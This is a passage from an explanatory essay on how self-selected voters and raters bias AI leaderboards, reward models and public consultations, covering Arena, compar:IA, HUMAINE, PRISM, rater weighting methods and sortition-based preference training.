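| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as dislike, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. Both parts of ImplicitRM still contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 without one part and to 0.65 without the other.

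They also used the resulting reward models to train small language models to refuse harmful requests. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.93 on the HarmBench safety test when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best of the other methods, and 0.84 with a reward model trained by counting silence as dislike.

Real clicks may be harder to learn from than simulated ones. The researchers varied the share of liked replies that got a click from 10% to 90%, and all the methods did worse as that share fell. On Meta's chatbot, 0.1% of messages get a heart, so even if users liked just one message in ten, only 1% of the liked messages would get one. The method also assumes that every click shows approval, although people sometimes copy a reply to show a friend how bad it is. And it can only estimate the preferences of people who use the product.

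### How Arena turns votes into scores

Public leaderboards avoid some of these problems by asking for a direct comparison. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad, and then learns which models wrote them. The models' reputations therefore cannot influence the vote.

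Arena converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a score so that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

This is the reward-model formula on a different scale. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, and a model that wins 70% of the time leads by 147 points. Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly by how they did against the same opponents.

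Arena tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". As with reviews, more votes reduce random error but do not by themselves correct for the bias in who chooses to vote.

Suppose 70% of software developers prefer model A to model B, compared with 40% of everyone else. If developers cast 60% of the votes, A wins 58% of the time and leads by 56 Elo points. If developers make up only 20% of chatbot users, A would win 46% of the time in a fair sample of users and trail by 28 points.

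Arena's voters seem to have very different tastes. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a statistical model to 115,396 English-language comparisons, allowing users to differ in how much they value accuracy, length, tables and other features. They then simulated choosing the best of ten language models' answers. An answer chosen using only the prompt would beat the best single model's answer 54% of the time, rising to 65% if the choice also used the user's tastes. The researchers point out that the votes reflect decisions both to use Arena and to vote.

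These predictions come from a model of votes rather than a live trial, and all the AI models involved date from 2025 or earlier. But if tastes differ this much, the ranking probably depends on who votes.

Arena can also adjust its scores for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that an earlier style adjustment changed the ranking but could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Either way, the adjustment changes which features of an answer earn credit but does not change who votes.

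### compar:IA and its volunteers

The French government runs a similar site called compar:IA, mainly to collect preferences in French. It opened to the public in October 2024 and had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Participation is voluntary and unpaid, and Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, acknowledge that users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. The site reaches many of its users through schools and other institutions, which reinforces this skew. Science, technology and education account for 32% of prompts. Because the site may publish any prompt, people are often reluctant to enter confidential questions from work.

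compar:IA does not ask for an account or for anyone's age, job or education. This makes it easier for people with little experience of AI to take part, but it also means that the operators cannot weight the votes to match the population. They cannot even tell whether one group of users is responsible for a model's position. Termignon and colleagues describe the leaderboard as indicative and say that its main purpose is exploratory and educational.

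The mix of voters may also change quickly. PIX, a national digital-skills platform, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the researchers expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026. If students' tastes differ from those of earlier visitors, models could move up or down the ranking without any change in their answers. Without information about voters, the operators would struggle to tell such a shift from a real change in a model.

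### Rising standards among Arena voters

Votes can also change because the same people become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only comparisons between models that had not changed, such as dated versions that companies promise not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of votes saying "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

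Harder prompts and changes to Arena's website don't seem to fully explain the trend. The rise was still 1.30 points a month among easy English prompts with a single question and answer, and it continued between changes to the voting page.

A change in who is voting could also make verdicts harsher, which is how Li and Hitt explained falling book ratings. Chen and colleagues could check for this on Arena because the data include a code for each voter based on their network address. Among the 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the whole trend. When the same code judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also were harsher the later they arrived, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for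 each later month of arrival.

The codes are imperfect because people in one office may share a network address. Returning voters were only 6% of all voters but cast 29% of the votes. Because they compare chatbots repeatedly, they may learn to spot faults faster than most users do. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that standards rose at the same rate in the general population. They also cannot tell whether voters expected more or read more carefully.

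The ranking was much more stable than the share of rejections. Voters can choose the better of two answers without a fixed idea of what is good enough. Over seven months in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend (95% range of about ±2 points), while rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points.

The finding also matters for ordinary feedback, because a thumbs-down is closer to a "both are bad" vote than to a choice between two answers. A developer who saw more thumbs-downs this year than last might conclude that an unchanged model had become worse. On Arena, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes would have seemed to be getting worse. Pooling several years of clicks to train a reward model would also mix users' standards from different years.

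Chen and colleagues propose a correction that uses the other models as a reference. For each of the 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An operator could make the same correction by keeping a few old models in circulation. The correction removes drift in standards that affects all models alike, but it does not remove any bias in who votes.

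### HUMAINE's recruited participants

Researchers can recruit participants and record who they are instead of waiting for volunteers. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this for a leaderboard called HUMAINE. They work for Prolific, which runs a panel of paid research participants, and they recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US from that panel. They aimed for similar numbers in 22 groups, each defined by country plus age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

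Participants earned £9 an hour. Each chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. They had to send at least three messages, and half of the conversations had six or more. They then compared the models overall and on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. An AI system warned participants who made little effort, and the researchers removed the fewer than 1.6% who got three warnings.

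Petrova and colleagues analysed the results with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups. For a given participant, the chances that A wins, the two tie and B wins are in the ratio

e^*η* : *ν* : e^−*η*.

Here *ν* reflects how often people call a tie, and *η* is A's advantage with that participant, which combines the general difference in quality between A and B with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. If *ν* is 0.23 and *η* is 0.3 for younger people but −0.1 for older people, A would win 58% and lose 32% of the comparisons judged by younger people, and win 40% and lose 49% of those judged by older people. The researchers estimated each group's adjustment cautiously, as MRP does, then averaged the adjustments using census figures.

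Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The order below it depended on who was judging, most of all on their age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

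Some of this movement is probably noise, because many lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate, so a small change could move them several places. But the 22 groups each supplied a similar number of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

Older people also called slightly more ties on overall quality, in 12.5% of comparisons compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. On trust, ethics and safety, participants of all ages called a tie 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely tested their safety. A leaderboard based on such conversations is therefore poor evidence about safety, even if its voters represent the public well.

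HUMAINE shows that an online leaderboard with too few older voters could rank models differently from a representative one. It cannot show how far Arena's ranking is from the one the public would produce, because Arena's voters are anonymous and nobody knows their ages.

HUMAINE's participants also selected themselves to some extent, by joining Prolific and accepting a study about AI. The researchers weighted for age, ethnicity and politics but not for education, gender or experience with chatbots, so participants may still differ from the public in those ways.

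## Choosing and weighting the raters whose judgments train a model

When a developer fits a reward model to people's comparisons, each comparison counts as a vote on how the AI system should behave. The developer chooses who votes by recruiting the raters, and people who use the finished system rarely know who they were. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers document their raters, found few details in Google's early Gemini reports. Google wrote that it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for some of its data collection, but did not make clear whether that included preference data.

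### How the mix of raters can reverse a result

Suppose 60% of people in group A prefer answer X to answer Y, compared with 20% in group B. If group A supplies 80% of the comparisons, X wins 52% of them (80% of 60% plus 20% of 20%). In a population split evenly between the groups, only 40% of people prefer X, so Y would win.

Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, if a share *p* of the comparisons favour X, the rewards r(X) and r(Y) that fit best satisfy

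r(X) − r(Y) = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

| Who compares the answers | Share from group A | Prefer X | Reward of X minus reward of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | 80% | 52% | +0.08 |
| Population | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |

The difference changes sign, so the developer would train the model towards X even though most of the population prefers Y. X beats Y whenever group A supplies more than 75% of the comparisons.

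Training can also magnify a narrow majority. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, is a common method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons. At the best possible fit, it multiplies the model's odds of giving X instead of Y by

[*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(1/β),

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a model that used to give X and Y equally often would give X 69% of the time after training on the rater pool. After training on the whole population's preferences, it would give X less than 2% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but it pushes in the same direction.

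Whether a skewed pool is a mistake depends on why the developer asked those people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence the designers could not get on their own from raters who have some authority over the outcome. A developer who wants evidence about whether proofs are correct might reasonably hire only mathematicians. Raters with authority resemble a small legislature that nobody elected, so their authority depends on their being randomly chosen and representative.

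### What pooling does to disagreement

Even with a perfectly representative pool of raters, developers must still decide how to combine the judgments of people who disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

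Suppose a chatbot advises American students on applying to college, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. These users would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Mentioning the grants is a small nuisance that makes each of them one unit worse off, while each of the other 20% becomes ten units better off. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units per user. But 80% of comparisons favor answers that omit the grants, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

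A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If the grants were worth only two units to each low-income student, the comparisons would be the same, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

With three or more answers, a reward model may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. This holds if raters compare every pair equally often, the developer has unlimited data, and the model can fit any set of scores.

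Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Preferred to its two rivals by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% (over Y) and 60% (over Z) | 60% |
| Y | 40% (over X) and 100% (over Z) | 70% |
| Z | 40% (over X) and 0% (over Y) | 20% |

A majority prefers X to each of the other answers, but Y gets the highest reward. If the developer had not generated Z, X would have won. X's supporters could also make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would reduce Y's count to 40%. Raters who care about the result therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

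Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on data from raters who had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, without giving the model labels to show which. On prompts written to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. A model that estimated ranges, and scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so 13% of the time and was only 2 percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

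The hidden context in that test was the raters' instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about raters with different values. A range of scores can show a developer that an answer divides the raters, but not whether the dissenters are as common in the population as in the pool.

### Copying the judgments of missing groups

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, they can correct the mix by weighting. In the example with groups A and B, counting every group B comparison four times would give the two groups equal influence and reduce X's share from 52% to the true 40%.

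Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, make the rater pool match the population by copying the judgments of under-represented raters, so developers can use their existing training software unchanged. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) first gives each rater an ordinary poststratification weight, which is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the rater pool. It then multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each rater's judgments that many times in the training data. Suppose six tolerant people and three sensitive people judge whether a tweet is offensive, and the population has equal numbers of each type. The weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR includes each sensitive person's judgment twice.

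Rounding weights to whole numbers can undo the correction. Weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1, but multiplying them by five first gives exact counts of 5 and 7.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, each with 12 human judgments. They created two types of rater by raising or lowering the chance of calling each tweet offensive by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on judgments from a balanced pool, two pools with too many tolerant raters, and a pool corrected with PAIR.

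With the unbalanced pools, the model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive became less accurate as the two types diverged. With PAIR, the estimates were about as accurate as with the balanced pool. The model's yes-or-no verdicts were equally accurate in all four cases, so a developer who checked only the verdicts would have missed the drop in the estimates' accuracy. For example, if 40% of people find a tweet offensive and the model estimates 30%, the estimate is off by 10 points but the verdict is still "not offensive".

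The results for hate speech were weaker. People applied that label in only 17% of cases, and PAIR did not clearly improve the estimates across all tweets, though it showed signs of helping on tweets that split the raters almost evenly.

The simulation is a favourable test because Eckman and colleagues knew every rater's type and the exact mix of types in the population. Real developers have to use traits such as age, which may be poor predictors of how easily someone takes offence. Copying raters adds no new opinions, so it reduces precision as any unequal weighting does, and PAIR doubles the influence of the three sensitive raters even if they are unusual.

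### The PRISM dataset

Tests on real preferences need a dataset that records who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. Participants answered a survey about themselves and then chatted with AI models about subjects of their choice, including values and controversial issues. They saw replies from up to four models at a time and rated each with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

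PRISM includes samples from the UK and the US meant to match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues used them to simulate letting different groups choose one model for everybody. They drew between 10 and 100 people at random, found the model those people rated highest, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others disliked. In the US sample, 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. A group of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population overall than a representative group, but its choices were worse for non-white people, a loss that average satisfaction alone would not show.

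When American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it only 45% of the time. Researchers can use a representative pool of raters to find the most acceptable single model, but many people will still prefer a different one.

### Choosing raters by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) treats PRISM's participants as volunteers for a citizens' assembly. Its method, Democratic Preference Optimization, uses LEXIMIN, the assembly lottery described earlier, to decide whose preferences train the model.

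The panel's quotas were set to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The number of people in each category had to be within 10% of its target, so a group making up half the population could fill between 45% and 55% of the seats. The largest panel that could satisfy every quota had 145 members. As in raking, the quotas covered each trait separately, so the panel could have the right numbers of graduates and retired people but too few retired graduates.

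The researchers turned ratings into comparisons by pairing replies that the same person had scored differently at the same point in a conversation, even if the scores differed by only one. They then used the lottery in two ways.

The *hard panel* method draws one panel of raters and trains only on their comparisons. It first averages each person's comparisons, so someone who made 100 has no more influence than someone who made ten. This matters because some raters do far more work than others. In the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which has 3,603 paid raters in five countries, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest 249.

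The *soft panel* keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of being selected. Suppose a panel needs one woman and one man, and the pool contains Ana, Ben and Cal. Ana is certain to be selected, while Ben and Cal each have a 50% chance. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the three people's average *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts their choices. The loss on a panel is (*A* + *B*)/2 or (*A* + *C*)/2, with equal probability, so its expected value is

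½ × (*A* + *B*)/2 + ½ × (*A* + *C*)/2 = *A*/2 + *B*/4 + *C*/4.

Soft weights of 1, ½ and ½, divided by their total of 2, give the same result. In general, if *k* is the panel size, πᵢ is person *i*'s chance of selection and *L*ᵢ is their average loss,

expected panel loss = (1/*k*) × Σ πᵢ*L*ᵢ.

This equality applies to the loss of any fixed model. A model trained on Ana and Ben may still behave differently from one trained on Ana and Cal, and either may differ from a model trained on the weighted preferences of all three.

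Sana and colleagues used DPO to train several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one on PRISM's own US sample. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers of these models and the untrained original from best to worst. Each model's score in the table is the average number of the other four models ranked below it.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
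| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard panel's model, trained on a tenth of the data, beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8% of judgments. The soft panel's model beat the all-rater model in only 52.0%.

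### The public constitution used as a yardstick

GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they followed 75 principles that Huang, Liao and colleagues created with members of the American public for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because the survey company's tools did not let them include it. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. This may have excluded a large minority of adults, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

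Participants proposed 1,127 rules for an AI chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting about 34 votes each. The researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant proposals and offensive ones, leaving 275. Software then divided the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

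group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2.

This score favours rules that both groups like. Suppose the first group has two-thirds of the participants. A rule with 98% support in that group and 70% in the other has 89% support overall but scores 0.69. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second rule would get in, despite having less overall support.

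The researchers set the cutoff so that the list contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as the principles Anthropic was already using. They then merged similar rules and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They acknowledge that these choices affect how well the result represents the public's views.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in mathematics and language understanding. Public input can therefore produce a usable set of principles. But the scoring rule left out many principles that divided the public, so a model can do well on these tests without representing both sides of a disagreement.

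### Other explanations for the panel's lead

Soft weights improved the score by 0.08, compared with 0.53 for the hard panel. Both aim for the same mix of people, so if the hard panel's gain came from being more representative, soft weights should have captured much of it. Even the 0.08 may not come from demographics, because the soft panel also gave each person equal influence before applying the weights, while the model trained on all raters gave more influence to people who made more comparisons.

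The two models trained on small datasets both beat the two trained on the full dataset. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training, so the hard panel's model used each comparison about 20 times and the full pool's model used each one twice. The repetition changed the small-dataset models more than the others. When the researchers shortened the small-dataset models' training so that all the models changed by similar amounts, the ranking stayed the same and the hard panel's lead over the full pool fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. So how much the models changed does not explain the result, but the shortened training still used each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times.

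A better control would train a model on 145 people drawn at random, without quotas. If it did as well as the hard panel's model, the benefit would have come from using a small dataset. Sana and colleagues did not run this test. They also drew only one panel, and a different one might have done better or worse. The 95% range for the hard panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation among the judge's rankings and does not account for variation between possible panels.

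Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's US study group, and 27 belonged to its UK group. The quotas covered seven traits but not country, so a married Protestant graduate in Britain could fill a place meant to represent Americans. The panel's model beat the one trained on PRISM's US sample in 57.6% of judgments. That would be surprising if the evaluation mainly measured how well a model reflects Americans' values.

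Some of the public's principles, such as giving clear and friendly answers, reward general quality. A panel whose members happened to give clearer feedback could therefore score well without representing anyone better. GPT-5.2 both wrote the 3,000 test questions and ranked the answers. Its five rankings for each question agreed closely, and it only slightly favoured longer answers. But comparing rankings by the same judge can't reveal a bias that affects all of them.

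The models ranked in the same order at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, though the hard panel's lead over the full pool did not grow steadily with size (0.49, 0.56 and 0.53). All three sizes are far below those of the leading models. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that matching the population's demographics improved it.

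### Differences within demographic groups

Demographic weights, like any weights, cannot fully correct for selection on the opinion itself. In the example with groups A and B, suppose 50% of the group B members who take rating jobs prefer X, compared with 20% of group B as a whole. Giving the two groups equal weight would put support for X at 55%, so X would win even though 60% of the population prefers Y.

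Members of the same group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that sorting raters into members and non-members of a community cannot capture attitudes to reclaimed slurs, because members disagree about these slurs. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) warns against the *ecological fallacy* of assuming that a group's average opinion applies to each member. It proposes training on several judgments from each group instead of a single representative judgment.

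Traits such as gender, race, age and politics affect raters' judgments on socially charged subjects, but do not consistently explain their disagreements on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research. An analysis of eight datasets, cited in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

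Raters' backgrounds can have only a modest effect on their judgments, even on political subjects. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest association was between a rater's political ideology and calling a post speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the US and the UK, to choose between two actions in various situations, and found similar preferences in every demographic group it recorded. Weighting by demographics would change little for questions like those.

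Individual users may differ more than groups do. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026, *Personalized Benchmarking*) ranked AI models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one for all users. The average correlation was 0.04 when they computed rankings with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, another way of scoring comparisons. Because the correlation depends so much on the scoring method, some of the apparent difference between users may be noise from having few votes per person.

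### Raters who contradict themselves

Weighting also assumes that each rater has a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar prompts and replies. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

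Those figures may overstate the problem for training. PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side, so the same greeting might score 50 next to a better one and 100 next to a worse one. Sana and colleagues avoided this problem by using only comparisons made at the same point in a conversation. But they counted differences of a single point, so some of their comparisons may reflect imprecise use of the slider more than a real preference.

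Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. For prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Random answers pull a group's result towards 50%. If half of group B's judgments were effectively random, its support for X would appear to be 35% instead of 20%, and Y's share in a population split evenly between the two groups would fall from 60% to 52.5%. Group B would lose much of its influence even though its weight was correct.

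In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale could explain part of the difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters might therefore discard the ratings of people who are really more tolerant, along with careless ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits.

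Working conditions might also affect judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to reward different answers. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members' preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging over more members would not remove the error. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but a test on existing data would be difficult because datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what raters had seen earlier.

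Even a stable, representative pool of raters can reward the wrong things. Research reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and to overestimate how factual assertive answers are. In PRISM, what people said they wanted from an AI system correlated only weakly with how they explained their choices after a conversation.

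### Recording traits and borrowing survey methods

Developers can't weight raters by traits that nobody recorded. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report no demographic information about their raters. Only 33 report age, and three report political leanings. Traits of that political kind did the most to improve Pew's opt-in surveys on political questions. Recruiting for particular traits, as Petrova and colleagues did for HUMAINE, avoids this problem but requires raters to disclose personal information.

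In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) propose using survey methods to collect training data, since few AI researchers are trained in data collection. In a set of slides, Eckman (2025) advises developers to recruit many different kinds of people, pay them adequately, write instructions at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, test the instructions first, and document everything so that others can repeat the work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of questions, which would show how stable the answers are without doubling the cost.

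Survey researchers have established ways to use weights once they have the data, but AI developers do not have established ways to use them in training. In a 2025 keynote, Eckman called for more research on which population to weight to and how to use the weights in training. Sana and colleagues chose American adults as the population and tested two methods, the hard panel and the soft weights. The two methods produced noticeably different models even though they targeted the same population.

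## Whom a summary should speak for and what it should disclose

Sana and colleagues could have chosen their model's users, or everyone its answers might affect, as the target population instead of American adults. Review sites and councils face a similar choice. They can describe only the views of people who took part, estimate what everyone concerned thinks, give more weight to people who cared enough to take part, or collect people's reasons without counting how many hold each view.

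### Describing only the people who spoke

"Of 59 reviewers, 20 were unhappy" is true if the count is correct, and anyone with the reviews can check it. It requires no guess about the hotel's other 941 guests. It also gives the hotel no chance to choose the weights that make it look best, and it avoids corrections that increase error, as political weights did for Pew's questions about personal finances.

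But travellers almost always read reviews to find out how a stay is likely to go, not to learn about the reviewers. Writing "reviewers" instead of "guests" makes the summary true but doesn't answer their question, and they will probably treat the 59 reviewers as typical guests anyway. The *Literary Digest* printed its 1936 totals without adjusting or interpreting them, and they still became famous as a wrong forecast.

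### Estimating everyone's opinion

The main argument for estimating everyone's opinion is fairness. If a council closes a street to cars, the closure affects residents who never heard about the consultation or who meant to reply and forgot. Counting only the replies gives those residents no influence.

Any such estimate depends on assumptions about people who stayed silent, and can attribute to them opinions they don't have. Suppose 3,000 of a town's 10,000 residents favour the closure, 2,000 oppose it and 5,000 don't mind. A pollster who leaves out the people who don't mind can report 60% support, although only 30% of residents want the closure. Keeping "don't mind" as an answer avoids this distortion.

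The council must also decide who counts as concerned. Suppose 5,000 commuters from outside the town use the street, 4,000 of them against the closure and 1,000 for it. Including them turns a majority of 3,000 to 2,000 for the closure into a majority of 6,000 to 4,000 against it.

### Treating participation as a sign of how much people care

A headcount gives the same weight to someone who would lose access to their driveway as to someone who walks down the street once a year. Writing to the council takes effort, so the people who do it may have more at stake, know more about the street or feel more strongly. If so, a consultation contains information that a poll of mostly indifferent residents would dilute.

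How much a reply reveals depends on how much more often people with high stakes respond than others do. Suppose the closure would seriously affect 10% of residents.

| Situation | Seriously affected residents who reply | Other residents who reply | Share of replies from seriously affected residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds it equally easy to reply | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| A campaign gives the others a ready-made letter | 50% | 30% | 16% |
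| Seriously affected residents are short of time | 5% | 5% | 10% |

When everyone finds it equally easy to reply, a reply is good evidence that the closure matters to the person who sent it. The campaign makes that evidence much weaker. If the seriously affected residents work long shifts or doubt that the council would listen, they may reply no more often than their neighbours, and a reply is then no evidence of how much the sender has at stake.

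Whether people participate often depends on their circumstances. Brandes and Dover found that hotel guests were more likely to write reviews when it was raining at home. Giving weight to guests' eagerness to review also counts strong feelings twice in star ratings, because an angry guest has already expressed that anger by choosing one star.

A council that wants to take account of people's stakes can ask where they live, how they use the street and what they would lose from the closure. People may exaggerate how strongly they feel, but the council can check their addresses. It would then have to disclose how much extra weight it gives the street's residents, instead of letting free time and campaign budgets determine how much influence people have.

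### Looking for reasons

Suppose one resident points out that fire engines can reach a care home only along the street in question. The council should look into this whether one person mentions it or 500 do. Receiving 500 copies of the same campaign letter gives the council no more reasons to consider than receiving one copy.

Self-selection still matters here, because people who stay silent keep what they know to themselves. If *k* people know about a problem and each independently has a chance *r* of responding and mentioning it, the chance that the council hears about it is

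1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 residents know about the fire engines. If each has a 6% chance of reporting it in an open consultation, the council has a 71% chance of finding out. If the council instead surveys 100 residents chosen at random, and they all answer fully, it has only an 18% chance, because each resident has a 1% chance of being selected. The survey would measure support far better, but the consultation is more likely to uncover the problem, and asking the fire service would be more likely still.

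One objection is that somebody has to judge which reasons are good, so officials could dismiss the ones they dislike. Requiring them to publish each reason with a reply would make this harder to hide. Another objection is that some reasons matter more when they apply to more people. "I would have to drive further" is a stronger argument if it is true of 5,000 people than of five, and a list of reasons can't show how many people each one applies to.

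### Ratings, consultations and training

The most useful product rating estimates how satisfied all buyers were. The general public's opinion matters less, since people who hate horror films rarely buy them. Few sites know enough about buyers who don't leave reviews to make a good estimate. The rest should summarize the reviewers' opinions and say that the summary covers only reviewers. If even one reviewer reports that a lamp caught fire, the summary should mention it. An opinion shouldn't count for more because the reviewer was eager to give it, since eagerness doesn't show how likely a shopper is to have the same experience.

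A public consultation is better suited to finding reasons for and against a proposal than to measuring support, because officials can still change the proposal. The percentages for and against describe only the people who wrote in, so officials shouldn't treat them as a vote. If officials need to know whether most residents support the proposal, they also need a random survey. They may have good grounds to give more weight to the people most affected, provided they ask respondents directly how much the proposal would affect them.

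No single approach suits training a model that answers questions about medicine, manners and politics, because the people best able to judge a drug dose are not necessarily the ones who should decide how a chatbot discusses an election.

### Three roles for raters

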